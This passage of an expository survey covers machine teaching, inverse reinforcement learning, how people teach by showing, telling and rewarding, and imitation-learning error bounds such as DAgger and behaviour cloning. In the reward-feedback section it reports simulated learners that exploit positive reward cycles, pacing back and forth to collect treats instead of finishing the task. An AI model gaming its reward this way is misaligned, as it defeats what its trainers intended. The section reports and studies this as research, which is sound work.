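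They also recruited people online to choose starting points for a robot on a foreign planet. When a participant clicked on a square, the program drew the best path from it, so nobody could perform the task badly. The participants' natural choices were still less than optimal, and instructions that explained the idea behind the program made them more informative. This experiment separates skill at a task from skill at choosing a lesson more cleanly than the advice experiments did.

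### Covering every boundary

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) points out a flaw in counting the surviving weights. If two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher shows both, the two inequalities combine into an equation. The weights that satisfy an equation form a slice with no volume, so the uncertainty estimate drops to zero and the program stops, even if the learner knows nothing about other features.

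Brown and Niekum aim instead for the set of all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal, which they call the policy's behavioural equivalence class. The learner doesn't need to find the true reward within this set. Doubling every reward weight, for example, doesn't change which policy is optimal.

In one example, a grid has two rows of three squares. The goal is at the top left, the square beside it is grey, and the rest are white. An expert who starts at the top right could go straight through the grey square but takes the longer route through the bottom row. If rewards shrink by a tenth with each step, this choice shows that the penalty for the grey square is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. An expert who starts at the bottom right has equally short routes with and without the grey square, so her choice shows only that grey is no better than white. The demonstration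 from the top right gives the learner enough information to act correctly anywhere on the grid.

For larger problems, the method works in four steps:

1. Find the expert's policy and the inequalities that define its equivalence class.
2. Discard the inequalities that the others already imply.
3. Work out which of the remaining inequalities each possible demonstration would establish.
4. Keep choosing the demonstration that establishes the most new ones, until none are left.

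Choosing the most informative demonstrations is a set cover problem. The program has to find the expert's policy only once and never has to simulate the learner.

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, where each example was a single action in a single state. Their method chose about 17 examples in one second, and the learner then took the wrong action in 0.7 percent of states. Cakmak and Lopes's method, with ten million random sets of weights, took almost three hours and stopped after about 8 examples, and the learner took the wrong action in 18.6 percent of states. With about 18 randomly chosen expert examples, the error rate was 10.1 percent. Brown and Niekum's method therefore removed over 90 percent of the errors left by random selection, using nearly the same number of examples, though random selection already led to the right action in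 about 90 percent of states.

A learner can gain more from examples chosen to inform it if it takes that choice into account. Brown and Niekum built a learner that favors rewards for which the demonstrations look both optimal and like the ones a good teacher would choose. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, it learned from fewer demonstrations than a standard learner. The demonstrations came from a teaching program, so the test did not show what happens when the learner mistakes an expert for a teacher, the error Milli and Dragan warn about.

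### When the learner cannot perceive what matters

These methods assume that the learner perceives every feature that affects the reward. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) show what can happen when the learner doesn't.

Five squares in a row are worth $-1$, $-0.5$, $0$, $0.5$ and $1$ point a visit. The expert moves right as fast as possible, then goes back and forth between the last two squares, which earns an average of $0.75$ points a step. The learner can tell only whether it is on the middle square, and it tries to visit that square as often as the expert did. Moving left and then going back and forth between the first two squares matches the expert equally well on this measure, so a perfect demonstration can lead the learner to the worst possible behaviour, which earns an average of $-0.75$ points a step.

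Haug and colleagues suggest demonstrating moves between the middle square and the one to its right. This earns only 0.25 points a step, but the worst case is much less bad, because the learner will copy either that behavior or its mirror image, which earns $-0.25$. If the learner is equally likely to choose either side, its average score is zero after either demonstration, so the less efficient one lowers the risk but doesn't improve the average.

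Their measure of this problem is the teaching risk. Let $w^*$ be the true weights, scaled to length 1, and let $M$ be the matrix that turns the true features into the ones the learner perceives. The teaching risk is

$$\rho = \max_{v} \; w^{*\top} v \quad \text{subject to} \quad Mv = 0, \;\; \lVert v \rVert \le 1 .$$

Each $v$ is a difference in features that the learner cannot detect, and $\rho$ is the most reward that an undetectable difference of length 1 can be worth. It is 0 if the learner can detect everything that affects the reward and 1 if it can detect none of it. In the row of squares, the learner perceives only one square, which is worth nothing, so $\rho = 1$. Adding a sensor for the last square would lower $\rho$ to about 0.77, and adding a second sensor for the first square would lower it further to about 0.45.

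If the learner matches the demonstrator on everything it perceives, the gap in their rewards is at most $\rho$ times the distance between their true feature totals. When $\rho$ is large, demonstrations alone cannot guarantee a good result, so the teacher has to change what the learner perceives, for instance by adding a sensor to a car or by telling a person about something she has overlooked.

In experiments on simulated grids, the learner did better when the teacher repeatedly added the feature that reduced $\rho$ the most than when features were chosen at random. It did slightly better still when the teacher simulated the learner's training with each available feature and added the one with the best result, but this took far longer and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. The bound was pessimistic, since learners often did well even when $\rho$ was fairly large.

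### Teaching an unfamiliar learner

A teacher rarely knows how the learner will use a demonstration, especially if the learner is a person. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023) study a teacher that doesn't know the learner's policy or how the learner updates it, and can watch only one attempt between demonstrations.

Their test is a simulated car on 40 short roads, with hazards such as stones, grass and pedestrians. In each round, the teaching program picks a road and watches the learner drive it once. It applies inverse reinforcement learning to this attempt to estimate the learner's current policy $\hat\pi$. It then chooses the demonstration with the largest ratio

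$$\prod_t \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

which picks out driving that comes naturally to the expert but that the learner would be unlikely to produce. The learner in the test actually used a form of behavioural cloning, so the teacher's picture of it as pursuing a reward was only an approximation.

The table shows how many demonstrations the learner needed, on average over 16 runs, before its expected reward came within 2, 1 or 0.5 points of the best possible.

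| How the teacher chose demonstrations | Within 2 | Within 1 | Within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| After watching the learner on a random road | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| After watching the learner on a chosen road | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| With full knowledge of the learner's policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |
| With methods that assume the learner never changes | 31 | 54 | 102 |

Watching the learner roughly halved the number of demonstrations needed to reach the strictest target, and choosing where to watch added little. The teacher in the last row treated old attempts as evidence about the current learner and did worse than one that chose at random. A teacher with outdated information about the learner may therefore do better choosing at random.

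Zayanov and colleagues left the set-cover method out of the comparison because earlier work had found it no better than random choice in this environment. The method finds a small set of demonstrations but doesn't order them, and order may matter to a learner that adjusts a little after each demonstration.

### Letting the learner ask

The learner can also choose its own demonstrations, so the teacher doesn't have to guess what it needs. Brown and Niekum used their set-cover lessons as a benchmark for this approach. On 100 random grids, a learner that asked for help where its policy might lose the most reward came close to the benchmark. A learner that asked where it was least sure which action to take did no better than one that asked at random, so uncertainty seems to be a useful guide only when it concerns something that affects the reward.

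*Give Me an Example Like This* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner that requests demonstrations of whole episodes, from a starting position to the goal. It practises by trial and error and predicts how much reward will follow from each action. After each episode, it averages the size of its prediction errors. If the average is high compared with recent episodes, it asks an expert to demonstrate from the recent starting position with the largest errors. With 60 demonstrations from a computer-generated expert, the learner reached expert performance in all three simulated navigation tasks. Two of the other methods tested did so in the easiest task, though the faster of them took about twice as many practice steps, and none did so in the harder two.

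Hou and colleagues then had 18 people demonstrate the easiest task with a joystick. When the learner chose the starting positions, it converged after about 42 percent fewer practice steps than when people chose them in advance, and people spent less than half as much time. Asking for whole episodes also worked better than asking for a few steps at a time, which required resetting the task and took people more than three times as long.

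Nine participants said they spread the starting positions evenly, two chose at random, and three began evenly and became more random. The other four looked for critical positions from which several routes were equally good. Cakmak and Lopes's program used a similar strategy, but it was teaching a learner to infer an unknown reward. Hou and colleagues' learner received its reward directly and needed help reaching the goal, so a position that revealed the demonstrator's preferences might not have helped it.

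Hou and colleagues conclude that people misjudge which cases are hard for a learner. Their data fit this, but the conditions they compared differed in more than the choice of demonstrations. When people chose the demonstrations, the learner received them all before it began to practise, and it used a different training algorithm. A fairer test would give the same learner demonstrations from both sources on the same schedule.

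Even a learner that chooses its questions well can't ask about a difference it can't detect. The learner on the row of five squares could not tell the last square from the first, so it could not ask about the last square's value. A teacher who knew about the sensor could have helped without being asked.

### Measuring what a demonstration does

An engineer who can retrain the learner has another option, which is to measure the effect of each demonstration. For a set of robot recordings $D$, the effect of one recording $d$ is

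$$\Delta(d) = J(A(D)) - J(A(D \setminus \{d\})),$$

the performance of the policy trained with it minus the performance of the policy trained without it. Recordings with a negative effect are candidates for removal. This requires no theory of what makes a demonstration informative and no judgement of the demonstrator's skill. A clumsy recording that shows how to recover from a spill can score higher than a flawless one.

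For 1,000 recordings, the direct calculation takes 1,001 training runs, and the engineer must then test every policy on the task. If a robot succeeds about half the time, 100 trials give its success rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, which could easily hide the effect of a single recording. Influence functions avoid the retraining by using the gradients of the trained policy to estimate how its performance would change if a recording counted slightly less in training. The same approach can help select reasoning traces for a student model.

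Scoring recordings one at a time can also mislead. If two recordings both show the reserve tin in the cupboard, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. If an engineer then deletes both, no remaining recording shows the tin there. The set-cover method avoids this by counting only what each new demonstration adds to those already chosen. An engineer can also avoid it by removing recordings in small groups and measuring again after each round.

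## How people change their behaviour when they teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that people would depart from expert behaviour to teach a robot. In the same year, Ho, Littman and colleagues tested the idea on people in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). They give the example of someone cooking a chicken. If she only wants dinner, she works as efficiently as she can without contaminating the other food. If a beginner is watching, she may wash her hands where the beginner can see, to show that raw chicken must not touch anything else.

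### Doing, observing and showing

Their model has three layers. In the first, doing, a person usually takes the actions that earn the most reward but sometimes makes mistakes. Let $R$ be the reward and $Q_R(s,a)$ the total reward she can still earn if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Then

$$P_{\text{doing}}(a \mid s, R) \propto \exp\big(Q_R(s,a)/\tau\big),$$

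where $\propto$ means "is proportional to" and a small $\tau$ means few mistakes. The probability of a whole path $j$ is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

In the second layer, observing, a learner watches the path, assumes that the person is simply doing the task, and works out how probable each reward is. If all rewards were equally likely beforehand,

$$P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j) = \frac{P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R)}{\sum_{R'} P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R')}.$$

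This is inverse reinforcement learning. In the third layer, showing, a teacher chooses her path by what this observer would conclude from it:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ she picks a path at random, and as $\alpha$ grows she settles on the most convincing one.

Ho and colleagues prove their main point on a grid three squares wide and two high. A person starts in the middle of the bottom row. Goal X is at the top left and goal Y at the top right, each two steps away. She can reach X by going left and then up, which makes her goal clear from the first step. She can also go up and then left, but after one step she could still be heading for either goal. The table shows the three layers for this example, with invented probabilities for the first.

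| Path | Taken by someone who wants X | Taken by someone who wants Y | Observer's probability for X | Taken by a teacher of X, $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up (ends at X) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 91% | 77% |
| Up, left (ends at X) | 0.40 | 0.16 | 71% | 23% |
| Up, right (ends at Y) | 0.16 | 0.40 | 29% | under 1% |
| Right, up (ends at Y) | 0.04 | 0.40 | 9% | under 1% |

Someone who just wants to get to X has no reason to prefer either route. But the observer is 91 percent sure that X is the goal after the clear path ($0.40/0.44$) and only 71 percent sure after the ambiguous one ($0.40/0.56$), so the teacher takes the clear path about 77 percent of the time. The observer is never certain, even after seeing the person arrive at X, because the model allows for people who wanted Y and made a mistake.

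The two routes to X differ only in how often someone who wanted Y would take them. The general proof shows that a teacher of X will favour the clear path whenever someone who wants X is at least as likely to take it as the ambiguous one, and someone who wants Y is less likely to. To teach her goal well, she has to consider how someone with a different goal would behave.

The formula for showing ignores how much effort a path takes. With a large $\alpha$, the teacher would cross the kitchen ten times to make the observer very slightly more certain. Ho and colleagues limit this by considering only paths that someone doing the task might plausibly take, up to a maximum length. Even so, the model predicts that teachers will sometimes walk in loops to repeat an informative step, as long as the extra steps take little effort.

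### What people did when asked to show

Ho and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 60 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They excluded one person from the first experiment because of incomplete data. In that experiment, participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. People in the "do" group earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached. People in the "show" group earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their path, and the partner didn't know which goal was correct.

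For two of the goals, the model predicted that showing would change the route. Over three trials for each goal, people in the "do" group entered the goal from the more revealing side 1.05 times on average, compared with 1.82 times in the "show" group ($p < 0.001$). The "show" group did this even though the partner would see them arrive at the goal anyway. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people in the "show" group swerved on the way in 0.83 trials on average, compared with 0.26 in the "do" group. Ho and colleagues suggest that the swerve was meant to signal that the person was heading directly for that goal.

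In the second experiment, people had to convey something that the end of the path would not reveal. The goal was worth 10 points and white tiles were harmless. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (minus 2 points), so there were eight possible sets of rewards. Everyone first learned the game by playing it. The "do" and "show" groups then both played for points, but the "show" group also knew that another person would watch and apply what they had learned on a different grid, and that this person's winnings would be added to the demonstrator's bonus. Ho and colleagues analysed 58 of the 60 participants, again because of missing data.

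People doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met. The "show" group revisited tiles an average of 1.38 times a round, against 0.10 for the "do" group. After they first stepped on a coloured tile, 87 percent of their visits were to coloured tiles, against 82 percent for the "do" group, and they spread those visits more evenly across the colours. To check whether the "show" group was just careless, the researchers fitted the models of doing and teaching to its paths. The model of doing could explain odd routes only as mistakes, and it fitted worse than the model of teaching even when it allowed for many mistakes.

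The two groups earned about the same number of points ($p = 0.80$). Participants lost no points for stepping on safe tiles or taking extra steps, so a detour took only time. The experiment is good evidence that people change their behaviour when they teach, but it doesn't show that they would give up reward to do so, as the human in the office game has to.

Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which searches for the reward that makes the observed behaviour most likely and does not account for teaching. Overall, it came closer to the true reward after learning from people who were showing than from people who were doing, and the same was true of paths that the two models generated. The reason is probably the same one that helped Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot. Someone who was only doing the task would be very unlikely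 to step on orange tiles repeatedly if each step lost them 2 points.

### Whether a learner should assume it is being taught

Milli and Dragan used the recordings from the second experiment when they found that a robot gained nothing by expecting a teacher. They call an expert, or a robot that expects an expert, "literal", and a teacher, or a robot that expects a teacher, "pedagogic". Their model of a pedagogic human does account for the reward she gives up by teaching. At each step she values the ordinary reward plus $\kappa$ times the rise in the literal robot's belief in the correct reward, where $\kappa$ sets how much she cares about informing the robot.

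Each robot had to name the correct reward out of the eight. The pedagogic robot did better than the literal one with simulated teachers, but slightly, though not significantly, worse with real people who were trying to teach. Milli and Dragan used the settings that earlier research had found to match human demonstrations best, so their model of teaching was not a crude one.

Some of the people asked to teach may not have been teaching. When both models were fitted to each person, the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 percent of those asked to teach, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of those asked just to do the task. In a simulation where 70 percent of the demonstrators taught and the rest behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent and the literal robot's hardly changed.

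This explains only part of the result, because at 90 percent the pedagogic robot would still have done better. Milli and Dragan conclude that real teachers must depart from the model in other ways, and that the literal robot is less sensitive to those departures too. They also gave the pedagogic robot a better model, in which each step is sometimes pedagogic and sometimes literal. This model predicted people's steps far more accurately, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve.

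A model that predicts a person's behaviour better can still lead to worse guesses about her goal. Milli and Dragan prove this with nine observations, which could be nine mornings in a kitchen. On three mornings the person wants tea, and she reaches first for the teapot twice and the kettle once. On the other six she wants coffee, and she reaches first for the kettle twice and the coffee jar four times. An accurate model predicts that she reaches first for the kettle on a third of tea mornings and a third of coffee mornings, so a robot that starts out undecided between the drinks stays undecided when she reaches for the kettle. A second model wrongly predicts that she reaches first for the kettle on two thirds of coffee mornings. A robot using this model guesses coffee when she reaches for the kettle, and is right on two of the three kettle mornings.

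The first model makes the nine observed actions four times as probable as the second does, but the second gives the nine correct drinks a slightly higher probability, about 15 percent compared with 12.5 percent. This depends on the robot not knowing that she wants coffee twice as often as tea. If it knew that, the accurate model would also give the better guesses. The wrong model helps only because its error happens to cancel another error. The example is therefore a reason to test a robot on how well it infers goals, but only a weak reason to prefer inaccurate models.

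Milli and Dragan propose focusing on the human teacher instead of the robot learner. A simpler robot might be easier to teach, and a person who teaches a literal robot well benefits without the robot having to guess how she teaches.

### Learning from the examples a teacher passes over

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues later had more success with a learner that expects to be taught. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), the learner adjusts numerical parameters a little after each example, as neural networks do. In each round, the teacher receives a random batch of 20 examples and the learner reports its current answer to each. The teacher, who knows the target, then sends the one example she expects to bring the learner closest to it.

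A naive learner treats this example like any other. Let $\nu$ be its parameters and $g(x)$ the gradient for example $x$, which is the direction in which a change in the parameters would increase the error on $x$ fastest. The naive learner takes a step of size $\eta$ in the opposite direction. The teacher-aware learner adds a second correction:

$$\nu_{\text{new}} = \nu - \eta\, g(x^*) - 2\beta\eta^2 \big( g(x^*) - \bar g \big) .$$

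Here $x^*$ is the example the teacher chose, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient over the whole batch, weighted towards examples that the learner estimates a helpful teacher would choose. The parameter $\beta$ is how deliberately the learner assumes the teacher chooses. At $\beta = 0$ the extra term disappears and the learner is naive again.

Suppose a coffee robot's teacher can choose from 20 scenes, 19 with a full jar and one with an empty jar, and picks the one with the empty jar. A naive robot learns only what to do about the empty jar, while a teacher-aware robot also infers that this is where it most needs correcting, because the teacher could have chosen any of the other scenes. It therefore updates its model further in the direction that distinguishes the empty jar from the full ones.

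Yuan and colleagues prove that the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress in a round as the naive one under certain conditions, mainly that the chosen example actually helps more than the runner-up. They compared the learners on simple prediction problems, image classification, simplifying equations, and inferring rewards on an 8-by-8 map. The naive learner improved somewhat with a helpful teacher. The teacher-aware learner improved much more and had converged within 2,000 steps, by which time the naive learner had made only limited progress on most tasks.

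The teacher-aware learner was also given the examples that the teacher rejected, but its advantage came mostly from the information about which example the teacher preferred, rather than from the extra data. A learner that averaged all 20 examples did almost no better than one that used a single random example. The teacher-aware learner also beat the naive one when it was given only one rejected example, chosen at random. It could even learn from a teacher who always picked the least helpful example, provided it was set up to expect this and used a negative $\beta$.

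In a smaller test with human teachers, participants saw a 5-by-5 map with good, bad and neutral squares, and the learner's current estimate of it. In each round they chose the most helpful of ten arrows, each showing which way to go from one square. Every participant taught both kinds of learner. The teacher-aware learner improved significantly more on all five maps, although it gained less from people than from the teaching program. It had no advantage with a teacher who chose arrows at random, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the learner treating the choice of arrow as meaningful when it was not.

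These results seem to conflict with Milli and Dragan's, but the participants had different tasks. Ho and colleagues' participants had to earn points and teach in the same walk, and could slip back into just playing the game. Yuan and colleagues' participants only had to choose an example, and they could see what the learner still had wrong. Assuming that someone is teaching is much safer when all she can do is pick a lesson from ten options. A robot that watches people cook can't be sure they are teaching, so Milli and Dragan's advice to take them literally is the better default there.

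### When telling works better than showing

A teacher can also explain the rule in words. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared explanation with demonstration in an online game for pairs. The learner had eight seconds to steer around a screen and collect objects worth plus 1 or minus 1 point each. The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which made eight kinds. Only the teacher could see their values. After each turn, the teacher either sent a written message or replayed the level while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the researchers asked the learner for the value of each kind.

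In the first experiment, 208 pairs finished the game. Some learners had to learn a simple rule, such as "blue is good", and others one of two rules that combined several features. Learners who received messages knew more of the values at the end, and their lead grew as the rule became more complex. Those who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. For instance, a learner who saw a teacher collect mostly triangles might decide that all triangles were good and everything else bad.

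One teacher's message was "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", which specifies the value of all eight kinds of object. A replay shows only which objects the teacher collected and which she left alone, and she may have left some because time was short.

Sumers and colleagues suspected that language did better because it can refer to features like colour and shape, so in a second experiment with 284 pairs they hid the features from half of the teachers. These teachers could still see which objects were good. Those using language had to refer to particular objects, such as the top two in the left corner, and their learners did much worse. Even on the simplest rule, these pairs scored fewer points than pairs that used demonstrations. Hiding the features made no noticeable difference to demonstrators, who could still walk to the good objects and let the learner see what they had in common.

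An earlier experiment, *Show or Tell? Demonstration is More Robust to Changes in Shared Perception than Explanation* (2020), found the same trade-off between robustness and precision. Precise messages also had a drawback, because many teachers who could see everything named the most valuable objects immediately but said only later, or never, that other objects were worthless.

Most of the demonstrations in the 2023 study were probably not very instructive. In 75 percent (1,078 of 1,430), the teacher got the highest possible score. Some of these teachers may have chosen the clearest of several equally good routes, as the teacher of goal X does, but few teachers gave up points to show the learner something. The study therefore mostly compares explanations with expert performances, and it may underestimate what a careful demonstrator could convey. The high scores also suggest that how much people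 change their behaviour when they teach depends on the situation. Ho and colleagues' participants could wander for as long as they liked without penalty, while these teachers had a few seconds and would have lost points.

The participants' ratings also suggest that demonstrating leaves most of the work of finding the rule to the learner. With the more complex rule in the second experiment, demonstrators found the game easy, but the people learning from them found it hard. When teachers used messages, both they and their learners found the game easy if the teacher could see the features and hard if she could not.

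Machines show a similar pattern. In a simulation with neural networks as both teachers and learners, *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found that demonstration worked better on easy tasks and language on harder ones. Language was also more robust when the teacher was not very competent.

These results don't show that telling is generally better than showing, because the game taught rules about visible features, which ordinary English describes well. Sumers and colleagues point out that people still teach music, dance, cooking and medical procedures by demonstration, even though these fields have large specialised vocabularies. They also tested the two methods separately, whereas a real teacher often talks while she demonstrates and can tell the learner which features to watch.

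### Rewards as messages

People also teach by praising and scolding. A reinforcement learning algorithm treats praise as reward and learns to maximise it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked whether people give praise with that kind of learner in mind, or whether they expect the learner to take it as a message that the action was right.

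The two kinds of learner can behave differently after the same feedback. Suppose a dog has to walk four steps along a garden path into the house, and its owner gives it a biscuit for every step forward and nothing for a step back. A dog that treats the biscuits as messages walks straight in and gets four, but one that wants biscuits can step forward and back forever, getting one every two moves. If a biscuit loses a tenth of its value with each move of delay, walking in is worth about 3.4 biscuits and stepping back and forth is worth about 5.3. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle. A teacher who thought of biscuits as incentives would avoid it, either by rewarding the dog only when it reaches the house or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel the gain.

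In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on single steps by virtual dogs in a garden. The scale ran from a mild shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of steps that earns more reward than punishment. The researchers had also asked participants what a dog would like, and 32 of the 39 thought it would prefer two scoldings and three praises to nothing. So most people could see that a dog might prefer such a loop to getting no feedback, but they still gave feedback that rewarded one. A repeat with 80 people, half using only physical rewards and punishments and half using only spoken ones, had the same result.

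In the second set of experiments, a dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever the participants did, and they reduced its rewards as it continued to perform perfectly. After two perfect days of the game, the dog still earned an average of 0.67 points for a six-step loop through the garden, on a scale where a treat counted as 1. After seven perfect days, it earned an amount for the loop that Ho and colleagues could not distinguish from zero, although participants still gave smaller rewards for individual correct steps.

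The third set of experiments is the most informative because the dogs actually learned from the feedback. In the first of these experiments, 180 people each trained one of six learning algorithms for ten days. Four of the algorithms tried to maximise reward, and two treated feedback as a message about which action was correct. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as a message reliably learned to go into the house. The others stayed outside collecting rewards. Participants did not reduce the rewards when a dog exploited the rewards, and they gave slightly larger ones to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were best able to exploit them. People also struggled to train the reward-maximising learners in two further experiments of the same size, one in which the dogs made no random moves and one in which the learners looked like children.

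In simulations, all six algorithms learned the task from a program that rewarded the dog only for entering the house and punished it for going into the garden or backwards. People had difficulty teaching it because they don't naturally give feedback this way, and watching their own approach fail over ten days did not lead them to change it.

People also look for a message in the feedback they receive. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one. An algorithm that simply adds up praise is therefore unlike the pupils people usually teach. Written feedback, which researchers also use to train language models, avoids some of the confusion because the teacher can state outright what was wrong.

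Changing the algorithm to treat feedback as a message looks more practical than retraining its teachers, but it requires an assumption about what the message means. Ho and colleagues' learners treated praise as meaning "this was the correct step". In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 participants used praise roughly that way. Another 16 praised the dog for being on the path at all, even when it was walking away from the house.

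## What happens when the learner leaves the expert's path

A robot that copies an expert almost perfectly can still fail after a small error. Suppose it learns to carry a cup of coffee to a table by imitating recordings of someone who always walks down the middle of the corridor. If it drifts a few centimetres to the left, no recording shows the corridor from there, so its next movement is partly a guess. A bad guess takes it further left, where the recordings help even less, and eventually it hits the wall.

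Covariate shift is a mismatch between the situations a learner trained on and the ones it meets later. A robot's own errors create this mismatch because its actions change what its camera sees next, whereas a program that recognises faces can get one photograph wrong without affecting the next. The same can happen to a language model, since each word it writes becomes part of the text it continues.

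### How fast the errors add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound from an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell. A task has $T$ steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert meets. At each step, the learner has a chance of about $\varepsilon$ of leaving the expert's path. In the worst case it never gets back and earns nothing more, which costs up to $T$ points. It has $T$ chances to go wrong in this way, so

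$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le T^2 \varepsilon .$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the learner can lose up to 10 points out of 100, even though it copies the expert correctly 999 times in 1,000. For a task of 1,000 steps, the bound is 1,000 points, the maximum possible loss.

The second bound is for a learner that copies the expert well in the situations it gets into itself. Let $\varepsilon$ be its error rate in those situations, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

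$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le u\,T\,\varepsilon .$$

To prove this, Ross and colleagues compare two runs. The learner starts each run and the expert finishes it, but in the second run the learner acts for one more step. That extra step makes the result worse by at most $u$, and only if the learner and expert would have acted differently. Adding up these differences over all $T$ steps gives the bound.

If the expert can correct any mistake while losing only 1 point, then $u = 1$ and the same numbers give a loss of at most 0.1 points instead of 10. If the mistake is dropping the only cup, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first. The hundredfold difference also assumes that the two error rates are equal. A learner that makes one mistake in 1,000 on the expert's path may make one in 100 on its own messier path, which would raise its bound to 1 point.

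Even very simple tasks can come fairly close to the worst case. Suppose a program has to write a row of 100 As. It copies the previous letter, but one time in 1,000 it switches from A to B or from B to A. If someone always showed it the correct previous letter, it would make an average of 0.1 mistakes a row. But it copies its own last letter, so after one slip it keeps writing Bs until it slips again. It therefore makes an average of 4.7 mistakes a row, according to a formula that Ross and colleagues take from Kääriäinen.

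### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's advice about the situations the learner actually reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task, including any mistakes.
3. For each situation the learner reached, the expert gives the action she would have taken there.
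4. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains again on everything.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in testing.

When the robot drifts toward the left side of the corridor, the expert says to steer right, and the next version of the robot learns from that example. In early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions herself, since an early version of the robot may get into situations that a better-trained one would never reach.

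Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies meets the second bound to within a constant. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, so the learner must be able to handle both the expert's path and its own detours. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in tests on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

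In DAgger, as in Cakmak and Lopes's method, each answer is still ordinary expert behaviour. Cakmak and Lopes's program had to calculate which starting points would be useful, while DAgger finds them by letting the learner make mistakes.

### When plain cloning is enough

Corrections are expensive, since an expert has to be available throughout training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that they are sometimes unnecessary. They study behavioural cloning with the logarithmic penalty from the first section. Let $n$ be the number of demonstrations, $R$ the most reward that one run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner could end up with. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

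$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R \,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} .$$

The length of the task does not appear in the formula. If the only reward is one point for finishing, $R = 1$ and a longer task needs no more demonstrations. If each step can earn a point, $R = T$, so a task twice as long needs twice as many demonstrations for the same shortfall, compared with four times as many under the older analysis.

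The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they are on the same path, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. However many disagreements a run contains, they can reduce its total reward by at most $R$. Training with this penalty keeps the chance of any disagreement to roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$, however long the run is. The older analysis multiplied the error rate per step by the number of steps, which overestimates the risk when many of the errors fall in the same few runs.

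This does not contradict the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound, because an engineer who knows only the error rate per step still can't rule out the worst case. Foster and colleagues' guarantee is based on the number of demonstrations and how the learner trains, and it requires some further conditions.

One condition is that the learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. This excludes, for example, an expert who uses information the learner doesn't have. If the learner can only approximate the expert's policy, the remaining error can again grow with the square of the task's length. Another condition is that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. With separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and so does the number of demonstrations needed, in which case corrections can help.

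The expert's consistency also matters. If she sometimes acts at random and each step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the number of steps, $T$, even when the other conditions hold. Foster and colleagues prove that asking for corrections does not, in general, remove this growth. The growth disappears if no single action, good or bad, changes the expert's expected total score by much.

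Even when the expert is consistent and mistakes are easy to recover from, they prove that no method of asking for corrections beats cloning on every problem. But they also find problems where asking for corrections helps a great deal. In one, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but her second follows a simple rule and can make up for any first action. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn to fix it with the second.

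In another example from Foster and colleagues, the expert's action in one place would reveal exactly which policy it follows. The expert has no reason to go there, so neither cloning nor DAgger learns anything from it. A learner that deliberately goes there and asks what to do learns the whole policy almost at once. They call these examples somewhat contrived, but the place resembles the cupboard with the reserve coffee, which an efficient expert never opens.

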